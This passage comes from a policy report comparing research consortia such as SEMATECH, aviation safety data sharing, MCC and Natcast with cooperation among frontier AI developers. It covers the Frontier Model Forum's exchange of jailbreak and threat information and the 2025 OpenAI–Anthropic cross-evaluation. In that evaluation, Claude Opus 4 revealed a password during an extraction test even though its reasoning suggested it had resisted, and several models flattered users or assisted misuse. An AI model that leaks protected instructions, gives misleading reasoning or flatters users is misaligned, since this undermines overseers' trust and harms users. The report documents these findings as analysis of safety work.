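Suppose there had been only two accidents, with weights of 1 and 0.5. If the projects had an 80% chance of preventing the first and a 20% chance of preventing the second, they would have removed (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 1.5, or 60%, of the risk. These estimates are useful for choosing between projects, but they depend on experts judging the likely success of measures their own organisations had chosen. They also leave out new kinds of accident.

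Actual deaths don't establish whether data sharing has prevented accidents, because a single crash can change the result. The table compares average yearly deaths on US airlines in three earlier periods with the average of 16 in 2002–2008. The averages are calculated here from the Bureau's figures and are not adjusted for traffic growth.

| Earlier period | Average deaths per year | Fall by 2002–2008 |
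|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | 31 | 48% |
| 1994–1996 | 262 | 94% |
| 1990–1996 | 130 | 88% |

The years 1994 to 1996 were exceptionally bad, so deaths would probably have fallen afterwards whatever anyone did. The FAA also used those years as the baseline for measuring progress towards its goal. The comparison depends just as much on when the later period ends. In November 2001 an airliner crashed in New York and killed 265 people. If the later period included that crash, but not the September 11 attacks, its average would rise from 16 to about 47, above the 1990–1993 average.

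Counting fatal accidents gives a steadier picture, because a crash that kills one person counts the same as one that kills 200. US airlines had 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017, according to official figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. The yearly average fell by about two thirds, even though airlines were flying more. The rate of all accidents, including minor ones, fell by only 28%. An industry focus on the deadliest kinds of accident would produce this pattern, but so would stronger seats and fire-resistant cabins, which make crashes easier to survive.

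Flying became much safer, but no estimate seems to separate the team's contribution from those of regulation, newer aircraft and better training. Producing one would be hard because the same improvement often belongs to several categories. Terrain warnings, for example, were one of the team's projects, a legal requirement and a standard feature of new aircraft, and crews had to learn how to respond to them.

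The timing rules out some of the larger claims for the team. Only 21 people died on US airlines from 1997 to 1999, before its measures could have made much difference. By April 2000 the team's members had begun to carry out measures against only two types of airline accident, according to the General Accounting Office's review *Safer Skies Initiative Has Taken Initial Steps to Reduce Accident Rates* (2000). SEMATECH's admirers made a similar mistake when they credited it with a recovery that had started before it was fully operating.

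Newer aircraft are unlikely to explain most of the improvement by 2007 either. Bozin pointed out in the late 1990s that manufacturers had already built many of the aircraft that would be flying in 2007 and had designed most of the others. New technology could therefore make a big difference by then only if airlines fitted it to existing aircraft, which the team was well placed to organise.

GAO had warned of this problem. It found that the FAA, its parent department and the joint safety programme had not agreed on how to assess progress towards the 80% goal. Five groups had begun to introduce safety measures, some of them for cabin safety, but only one had a way to check whether its measures worked. Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether a single measure works, so GAO recommended tracking more common events. This was good advice, and ASIAS later made it easier to follow, as with the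 false terrain alarms. But the 83% figure has been more useful for publicity than for deciding which measures to copy.

### Collecting data and using it

The FAA was slower to analyse its data than to collect it. An audit for the inspector general, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (Guzzetti, 2013), found that ASIAS still lacked advanced capabilities six years after it began, and that FAA inspectors had limited access to it. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most inspectors and analysts did not use the system, and that the FAA was still "years away" from using it to predict problems.

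Keeping confidential reports from inspectors helps reassure airlines that they won't be punished for them. But inspectors may then overlook problems that airlines have already described. The FAA had improved ASIAS by the time of the inspector general's follow-up audit, according to HSToday. But weeks before a midair collision, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *DOT Top Management Challenges (FY 2025)* (2024) again told the agency to improve its data analysis, this time to prevent close calls between aircraft on runways.

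### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The helicopter was using Route 4, which the FAA had placed very close to the landing path for one of the airport's runways.

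The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found a great deal of earlier evidence of the danger. Price (2026) presented the data to the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

| Evidence recorded near the airport | Average frequency |
|---|---|
| Written reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
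| Cockpit alerts telling pilots how to avoid a collision | 15 a month |
| Aeroplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Aeroplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| Aeroplane and helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |

The last two figures cover January 2018 to February 2025, so aeroplanes and helicopters came within 500 feet of each other more than once a week, on average, for seven years. The larger figures need more caution, since aircraft near a busy airport can pass within a nautical mile of each other without much danger.

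The reports also described several of the conditions behind the accident, including complicated airspace, poor radio communication, controllers doing more than one job and helicopters flying too high. Flight-tracking data confirmed that helicopters were flying too high on Route 4, where 49% had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

Different organisations held different parts of this evidence, and access varied by system. Jets' onboard equipment recorded collision alerts that the helicopter operators involved did not know about. The Army had no programme for analysing flight data from its helicopters, so it didn't know how often they flew too high. Few of its crews took part in voluntary reporting, and its own safety system contained no near misses around the airport. The Department of Defense had been a member of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team since the 1990s, but this did not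 ensure that Army crews reported problems or learned about other people's.

The FAA had much less excuse. In March 2025 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, announced that investigators had found 15,214 close encounters that occurred between October 2021 and December 2024. She said the FAA could have used the data "any time" and called its failure to act "stronger than an oversight", according to FlightGlobal. Homendy said the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but it may have come from one of the FAA's automated systems, which uses radar and similar data. That system averaged 390 events a month, the same rate as 15,214 events in 39 months. If so, the FAA could have known about these events without anyone reporting them.

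Nobody acted, partly because the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and so no number that would have forced it to review the route. The same airspace had 390 close encounters a month or fewer than six, depending on the distance chosen. Early estimates from ASIAS conflicted with later ones, and the NTSB had to form a special group to establish what the records contained. The FAA also did not use some of its systems to track close encounters before the accident.

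A helicopter working group had also proposed changes to make Route 4 safer, but its work was largely informal and the FAA did not adopt the changes. Price reported that the FAA's air traffic managers had failed to create a good safety culture and that staff feared retaliation for raising concerns. A controller could therefore fear retaliation even for reporting a problem through a formally non-punitive programme.

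The FAA also held itself to a lower standard than it held the airlines. It expects them to collect information about hazards and share it with others, but its guidance for its own air traffic service did not require this. An airline that ignored a known risk could expect more FAA inspections, whereas the NTSB could not force the FAA to follow its recommendations. The NTSB blamed the accident on the position of the route, the FAA's failure to review routes and available data regularly, and its failure to act on earlier recommendations.

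The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's methods did not fill the gap. The team had once included midair collisions in its work on remaining risks. But its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), a chart that ranks types of accident by the risk they cause, covers 65 accidents and has no category for midair collisions. A team that sets priorities partly by past losses will tend to neglect a type of crash that hasn't happened for decades. GAO had warned in 2000 that past accidents might not predict future ones, and ASIAS was supposed to help with this problem.

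The FAA had enough information to see the danger before the collision, but nobody had both the duty to look at it and the authority to move the route. The collision therefore does not show that sharing data is useless, though more data from airlines would not have fixed this problem.

The FAA has since started to bring its safety work together. In January 2026 it announced a new office that would apply one risk management system across the agency (FAA, 2026). The new U.S. Aviation Safety Team combines the airline, private aviation and helicopter teams with ASIAS, which should make it less likely that no team takes responsibility for a problem between jets and helicopters. Members will enter hazards in a common registry, assign them to a team and track what happens. But under the FAA's 2025 proposal, the details of a hazard would normally stay confidential until the members had validated it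 and approved its release. If they disagreed about a route like Route 4, the public might not hear about it until after an accident.

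## Which conditions decide whether a consortium succeeds?

Four consortia are a poor basis for general rules, especially when they became well known partly because they lasted. The features they share may be just as common among consortia that broke up after two years and left little record. According to the IC2 Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, firms formed more than 200 consortia in the years after the first American for-profit research consortium opened in 1982.

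The four also succeeded at different things, from improving chipmaking equipment to getting airlines to share safety data. All four meet a modest definition of success, which is that rivals contributed what they would normally have kept to themselves and many of those rivals used the results.

### What 145 Japanese consortia gained

The broadest evidence comes from Japan, where the government sponsored research consortia for decades. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 consortia that started between 1980 and 1992. They measured success by patents in the classes that Japanese Patent Office officials identified as closest to each consortium's goals. They counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared the counts with those of similar firms that had not joined.

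Once a consortium began, its members patented more in its field. Firms outside it did too, though the increase was smaller, perhaps because the government had picked fields that were already growing. A simple comparison implies that members took out between 14% and 180% more patents than outsiders, depending on the year. A stricter test, which compared each firm with its own earlier record, put the gain at only about 5%. That test used American patents, which Japanese firms sought only for their more promising ideas. The gap suggests that much of the apparent benefit arose because strong firms were more likely to join.

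Members' lead over outsiders shrank as a typical consortium approached its end, then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms were holding discoveries back until the project was over. Before 1990, patents from the joint research often belonged to the consortium rather than the firm that made the invention, so a firm could gain by waiting. Firms may also simply have needed time to develop the results in their own laboratories.

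To find out which consortia did best, Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how similar the members' research was. If firm A has aₖ patents in field k and firm B has bₖ, their similarity is

T = Σaₖbₖ / √(Σaₖ² × Σbₖ²).

T is 1 if two firms divide their patents among fields in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no field. If one firm has three patents in lasers and four in displays, and the other has four in lasers and three in displays, T is 0.96. Branstetter and Sakakibara also counted how often members sold competing products.

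Firms gained more from consortia whose members did similar research, and seemed to gain less when members sold competing products. In one version of the analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in research similarity was associated with roughly 14% more patents, and the same increase in product overlap with roughly 8% fewer. Only the research result held up in the strictest test. Consortia therefore seem to work best when members do similar research and sell different products, though the evidence on products is thin.

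Consortia also did better when their managers described the research as basic. Whether the work was centralised or spread among the members made no clear difference. Bigger budgets didn't seem to help much either, and Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that a consortium's design matters more than its budget. That may be too strong, because they didn't know how members had divided the budgets and assumed equal shares, and errors of this kind tend to hide a real effect.

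In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) found that frequent participation in consortia raised firms' research spending and productivity. Irwin and Klenow, however, estimated that SEMATECH's members spent less on research. Joint research probably replaces a firm's own work in some cases and prompts more of it in others.

The Japanese results also leave large gaps. The government was involved in every consortium in the sample, so the results can't show whether public support is necessary. Patents are the wrong measure for a body like the Structural Genomics Consortium, which refuses to take any out.

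### MCC, the consortium whose members didn't use its research

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a for-profit consortium that opened in 1982. Ten American computer and chip companies founded it because they feared a Japanese plan to build a computer that could approximate human thought. Each paid $500,000 for shares and then subscribed to the projects it wanted. The results were confidential, so outsiders could not easily free ride. Congress changed antitrust law in 1984 to make such ventures legally safer.

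But members soon began to leave. *Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium* (Los Angeles Times, January 1987) reported three departures in one week. By 1994, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*, annual revenue had fallen from a peak of $70 million to about $40 million, almost 40% of it from government. An executive at Honeywell, a founding member, complained that his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and got nothing for it. In 2000, MCC's board voted to dissolve it.

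The founding companies had planned to lend MCC their own researchers, who would later bring the results back to their companies. Bobby Inman, MCC's first chief executive, found that the companies offered only the people they could spare. He turned many of them down and hired about 90% of the researchers from outside, some from universities. Members were also reluctant to describe their problems in detail, in case their rivals heard about them.

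MCC's researchers often chose topics that interested them, according to Werner (1994), in *He Built It, But They Didn't Come*. Werner had been in charge of passing on the results of MCC's chip-design programme. In the late 1980s, 70% of that programme's software used LISP, a programming language that none of the members ever adopted. Few people read the reports MCC sent out, and one company wouldn't pay for an interested employee to make a two-day trip from Dallas to Austin.

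Some of MCC's research was good. Katherine Hammer wrote software there for moving data between databases, but none of the companies that had funded it wanted to bring it to market. She left to sell it herself, and her company made $3.5 million in its first full year of sales. One member, NCR, regularly sent scientists to MCC to look for technology it could use, but Texas Monthly describes NCR as an exception.

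The decline may also have come from the collapse of the mainframe business, in which several founders had invested heavily. These companies would probably have cut their outside research even if MCC had been better run. Still, members had begun to question their returns by 1987 or 1988, and they complained mostly about research they couldn't use.

### The national chip centre that lost its operator

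The National Semiconductor Technology Center followed SEMATECH's model more directly. Congress ordered the Department of Commerce to set up the centre as a consortium of government and industry, and CSIS urged its planners to copy SEMATECH's flexible management and its use of engineers on loan. The department arranged for a new non-profit company, Natcast, to run it. About 200 companies and academic institutions registered as members, and Natcast planned three large research facilities. In January 2025, days before a change of president, Natcast signed a ten-year agreement to operate the centre. Its federal funding came to $7.4 billion.

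In August the new commerce secretary, Lutnick (2025), declared the agreement void. An agency may create a corporation to act on its behalf only if a law specifically allows it, and Lutnick argued that no law had allowed Natcast. The Justice Department agreed, although it had earlier "suggested informally" that the plan was legal (Zhang, *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, 2025). Natcast laid off its staff and stopped operating in September. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) puts the loss at $64.1 million and at least two years of planning.

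In April 2026 the department published a charter under which it would run the centre itself. A month later it had not consulted the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part. GAO found that the department had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements.

The Department of Commerce has also given research money to individual companies, often in return for shares. GAO counted three such awards worth $900 million. In October the department signed letters of intent with four more companies for up to $389 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026). The money may pay for useful research, but it doesn't give rivals a place to work together.

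Natcast shows the danger of depending on a single funder, although it closed too early to show whether its members would have shared anything. The federal government provided virtually all of its money, so nobody could keep it going when the government withdrew. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, paid half the budget from the start. A consortium can begin with public money alone if the government is patient. The Belgian centre IMEC began this way in 1984, and industry now provides most of its budget.

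Natcast's closure may also make the next attempt harder. A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had spent years on Natcast "only to have it go away", and that many would now decide not to take part. Zhang's sources had overseen Natcast or served on its board, so they were not neutral, but companies would probably be less willing to join a second time.

### Eight conditions compared

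Eight conditions recur in these histories. The table compares the four consortia and also includes MCC, because it had several of the same advantages but still lost its members' support.

| Condition | SEMATECH | Innovative Medicines Initiative | Structural Genomics Consortium | Commercial Aviation Safety Team | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common problem that members don't compete on | Yes, once it turned to equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
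| Benefits that depend on contributing | Yes | Yes, in its data projects | Few | Mainly for people who report mistakes | Yes |
| Neutral body that holds secrets | Only for comparing factories | Yes | Little need | Yes | Members told it little |
| Legal protection | Antitrust law | Contracts | Ban on patents, so little to dispute | Limits on punishment and disclosure | Antitrust law |
| Public money or an outside threat | Both | Money | Money | Both | Threat, later some money |
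| Members' own staff doing the work | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Measurable goal | Yes, but it changed | Only later | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freedom to change the agenda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four worked on a problem their members shared, and had some form of legal protection, public support and the freedom to change course. They differed in how much they reserved for contributors, whether they needed someone to keep secrets, how much of the work members' staff did and how clear their goals were. MCC also had legal protection and could change its agenda, so those two conditions are not enough for a consortium to succeed.

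### What a consortium can't do without

A consortium seems to need a problem that its members share. SEMATECH made little progress until it found one in equipment. Members can still compete with one another, but success depends on whether they can accept their rivals having the results. The ten drug companies in MELLODDY competed fiercely over the data they used, but they never showed one another the data, and all of them were content for their rivals to have the better model that came out.

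Firms may not know which problems they share until they are allowed to talk. Gordon Moore recalled in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) that fear of antitrust law had kept chipmakers from comparing notes except at certain conferences. Once they could legally discuss SEMATECH's work, they found that they were all working on essentially the same problems.

Some legal protection therefore seems necessary too, but the kind depends on what members fear. Chipmakers worried about antitrust suits, drug companies about losing their secrets, and pilots about losing their licences. The protection also has to be dependable. Informal advice from the Justice Department did not help Natcast once a new administration rejected it. A neutral body is necessary only where members share secrets that could be used against them. The Innovative Medicines Initiative probably could not have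 built its toxicity database without one, but the Structural Genomics Consortium has less need for one because it publishes nearly everything.

Each member also needs people who are ready to use the results. This was probably the most important difference between SEMATECH and MCC, which were both in Austin, began as responses to Japan, and had AMD and Motorola among their founders. SEMATECH's members lent it good engineers who, CSIS reports, had enough prestige at their own companies to get the results adopted, whereas MCC had few such people.

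The same difference may explain why basic research worked in Japan but disappointed MCC's members. Branstetter and Sakakibara learned from interviews that Japanese firms often ran their own research alongside a consortium's when they thought the technology would sell, so they had people who understood the joint work and could build on it. The Structural Genomics Consortium relies less on borrowed staff, but it can count on academics around the world to use what it publishes.

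Finally, a consortium needs funders with a reason to keep paying. Members can pay for exclusive benefits, and a government or charity can pay because it wants the results to be public. SEMATECH had both kinds of funder at first, while the Structural Genomics Consortium relies increasingly on public programmes. MCC reserved its results for subscribers, but this gave them little reason to keep paying when they didn't want the results.

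### What merely helps

Public money makes joining a consortium cheaper and can keep one running in the early years, when there are no results to show. But public money isn't strictly necessary. Ten companies founded MCC without it, and thirteen chipmakers later paid for the move to larger wafers themselves.

An outside threat also helps bring rivals together, though it can lead them to work on the wrong problem. MCC's founders were responding to a giant Japanese computer that never became much of a threat, while their own industry was moving to smaller machines. The aviation team could identify the right problems more reliably because it could study crashes that had already happened.

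Moore thought that a consortium without "a very specific charter" might achieve no more than a single laboratory. The Innovative Medicines Initiative got companies to share data before it had good indicators, so a measurable goal can't be essential, though such a goal does make failure easier to notice. A Honeywell executive said he asked MCC's researchers what they expected to accomplish, and none of them could tell him.

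Freedom to change the agenda is useful when the first plan is wrong, as SEMATECH's was, but MCC changed course several times without recovering. In the early 1990s its third chief executive, Craig Fields, encouraged researchers to turn their work into start-ups, and the board unanimously approved a subsidiary to support these companies. Researchers began to expect their projects to become businesses, and members felt neglected. A jury then awarded more than $26 million in damages against MCC because a company it had backed had misused another firm's trade secrets. MCC's next chief executive closed the subsidiary soon after arriving and planned to borrow more staff from the members, as the founders had intended.

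## What have frontier AI developers already pooled?

By the end of 2026, frontier AI developers had jointly paid for some outside research and exchanged confidential warnings, and two of them had tested each other's models. Unlike SEMATECH's members, they don't seem to have lent researchers to a joint laboratory. Most of the shared work runs through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

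### Who belongs to the Forum, and what it can afford

The Frontier Model Forum admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024. All six member companies had a seat on its board at the time of its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The members did not include Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral or any Chinese developer.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, to join, a company must be able to build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years. These rules make membership a sign of good practice, but they may keep out the developers whose mistakes the others could learn most from. By contrast, the aviation database ASIAS includes the operators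 of nearly all US commercial flights.

The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members had split the entire 2025 amount equally, each would have paid $500,000. That is half of SEMATECH's smallest annual dues in the late 1980s, even before adjusting for inflation. A $3 million budget can pay for meetings, papers and a small staff, but not for a research laboratory.

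In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had working groups on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI models, and frontier AI frameworks, which are company policies for testing models for dangerous capabilities and responding to the results. By June 2026 it had added a group on nuclear risks, according to its *Updates* page.

The biology group brings together experts from inside and outside the companies. One of its papers proposes three tiers of safety test results, which companies would publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. Another describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. This work is useful because companies with very different thresholds would find it hard to compare results, but none of these papers obliges members to change anything.

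The Forum's annual report doesn't include the number of staff. Four of the Forum's six board members had jobs in policy, public affairs or global affairs, which suits a body that writes guidelines and talks to governments. People who attend its working groups probably take some ideas back to their employers, but they will learn less from occasional meetings than the engineers lent to SEMATECH learned from months in a shared laboratory.

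### A $12 million research fund

The Frontier Model Forum's members have funded research together mainly through the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023 with $12 million. The money came from the Forum's four founders and from philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum doesn't list Amazon or Meta among the fund's supporters.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients, who worked on tests for biological risks, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The average grant across both rounds was about $400,000, enough for a small team but not for experiments on the scale developers can run themselves.

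One grant funded SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many of them based on photographs or microscope images. The test measures whether a model could help someone troubleshoot an experiment, a skill that is harder to learn from a textbook. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons but had not published them by the end of 2025, because reviewers were still considering whether the prompts might help an attacker.

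The two rounds left less than $3 million of the original $12 million, before any other grants or management costs. The Meridian Institute, which first managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum planned to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent problems. As of September 2026, the latest grants in its news list were those it had announced in December 2025. The fund has paid for real research, but it can do little more unless its donors add money.

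Governments have also tried to bring developers together. Under the Biden administration, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a consortium to develop methods and standards for measuring AI safety. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*, the consortium includes civil society leaders and other experts as well as companies, which makes its membership broader than the Forum's. The announcement lists the consortium's aims but doesn't report any results.

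### Exchanging warnings in private

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that people can exploit in a model, for example through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards, or by tampering with its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission, including information about who is behind them.
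- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement is voluntary. It allows members to share this information but doesn't seem to require them to, so a company could sign it and contribute very little.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum set up legal and technical systems to keep the exchange confidential, and used the shared material to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. This goes well beyond the original announcement, although the Forum gave no figures. It also planned to try sharing information with companies outside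 the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

The clearest example of cooperation concerns a commercial threat. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The American companies suspected Chinese competitors of doing this in violation of their terms of service. A customer blocked by one company can move to another, so each has good reason to warn the others.

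This shows that fierce rivals can exchange sensitive information quickly when they all lose from the same activity. But reporting an outsider's attack is much easier than reporting one's own mistake, so this is weak evidence that a developer would warn its rivals if, for example, its own model had deceived its staff or helped a user do something dangerous. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself called for clearer protections to encourage responsible sharing.

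### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Each company gave the other access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Both also relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would otherwise have blocked parts of the tests.

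OpenAI ran four groups of tests on the Claude models.

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | Generally well, and slightly better than o3 in one test |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused as many as 70% of questions, and had low accuracy on those they answered |
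| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a goal | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3, while Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering |

In one test, OpenAI put a password in the model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on the easier version. But in another case, Opus 4 recognized an attack and worked out that it should return a blank answer, then revealed the password while explaining why. A developer that looked only at the model's reasoning would have thought it had resisted the attack.

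Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, among other things. The Claude models were more cautious, but often flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned, meaning that they showed no strong tendency to pursue harmful aims of their own.

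The results are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Each knew its own models better, and OpenAI developed some of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, then ran the same attacks on Claude. Automatic grading also caused errors, which made the Claude models look worse than o3 in one jailbreak test until OpenAI corrected for them. The main benefit was probably that each company saw how its models did on tests it hadn't designed and had a reason to re-examine its own.

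The exercise seems to have taken little effort. OpenAI described the tests as "straightforward to run" and thought that common software and standards would make future rounds easier. The companies also risked little commercially, because they gave away no unreleased models, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time it published the results. But soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Techzine.

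### Why was there no second round?

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. As summarised by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), the proposed legally binding agreement would have given each company API access to models the other was already selling, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

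OpenAI and Anthropic reached the contract stage of a deal to test each other's AI, then abandoned it "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Musk had proposed something similar, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". As of late September 2026, the two companies had apparently not repeated the exercise, and no other developer had joined them.

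Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests two possible obstacles. A rival with access to a model could learn its weaknesses or use its answers for distillation. A written warning from a rival could also become evidence in court if the company released the model anyway and it caused harm. Musk thought the liability in such a case "would be enormous".

Legal liability seems the more plausible of the two explanations. The proposed deal covered only models that paying customers could already query, and it barred each side from keeping the other's data, so it would have barely increased the risk of copying. Regular testing under a contract, however, would have produced a steady supply of written warnings. Those warnings may be a good reason for the public to want such tests, but a company's lawyers could easily see them as a reason to refuse. Nobody outside the talks has confirmed either explanation.

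### What developers promised in Paris

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies agreed on a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. They promised common methods for evaluating frontier models, outside testing and better sharing of alerts about serious incidents.

Published lists of the signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies and six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain). The Dutch government's list, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face but not Google, Meta or Amazon, so only half of the Forum's six members signed.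 The United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Some of the promises are fairly specific. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public collection of them, which could also include testing tools and methods. Developers promised to be able to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. If companies publish comparable results, outsiders will be able to check at least one of these promises.

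The commitment to outside testing is much weaker. Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices, so a company could reasonably claim that it already does enough. The declaration also commits signatories to follow safety standards recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation, but this commitment has little effect in a country without such standards.

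The signatories of the Paris Call commit to information sharing and early warning systems, but they promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. The Paris Call is best treated as a list of commitments to check in a year or two.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to reports summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. In September they hoped to launch their own body by early 2027,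 though its powers to enforce the standards were still unclear.

### Is the cooperation working?

Pooling among frontier AI developers is arguably progressing, though slowly. The Frontier Model Forum began with papers on good practice, then got six rivals to sign an information-sharing agreement, and within a year reported that they were using it. Two competitors also tested each other's products and published unflattering results. The older consortia started slowly too. SEMATECH spent its first years on plans that its members didn't want, and the Innovative Medicines Initiative took several years to adopt useful indicators.

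The Forum's secrecy is not evidence of failure either, because publishing its collection of jailbreaks would help the people its members are trying to stop. A company might also refuse to report a weakness if it expected the report to become public.

But the Forum could publish much more without revealing any of this. It could state how many warnings members exchanged, how many companies contributed at least one, and how many warnings led to a fix. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team kept airlines' data confidential and still disclosed how many safety measures it had adopted and how many came from the shared database. The main public evidence that the Forum's private channel works comes from the Forum itself, which is funded by the companies that use the channel. When Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress about the channel, he referred lawmakers to the Forum's own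 progress update for details.

Independent evaluators could provide better evidence, but developers have been reluctant to let them publish freely. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside reviewers should be free to publish their main findings unedited, and OpenAI soon took a similar position. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two Reuters sources who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in early October. The companies feared reviewers would expose trade secrets.

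Anthropic replied that reviewers it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, though it kept a right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it usually removed only secret details, and that reviewers could disclose when it had made large cuts. One contract that Reuters saw, however, would let reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent.

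The negotiators also discussed banning reviewers from working at two companies at once. This would make leaks less likely, but it would stop any reviewer from comparing developers first-hand or noticing that two of them had the same problem. The drug companies in eTOX had a similar fear, but they all entrusted their old toxicity studies to the same charity. Frontier developers have agreed to share some warnings through the Forum, but they have not given any outside organisation a comparable view of all their safety work.

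## Which AI safety research could rivals share?

Each of the four consortia found a problem whose solution its members were willing to share with rivals. Frontier AI developers compete on some parts of safety, so they can look for such problems only in the others.

### Is safety common ground?

If one company's model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the harm would reach people everywhere, including its rivals' staff and customers. Governments would probably respond by restricting every developer, however careful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that developers can reduce risk more by working together than by making small improvements alone, and that cooperation would give each a stake in the others' standards. A company that accepted this argument would want its rivals to copy its best safety methods.

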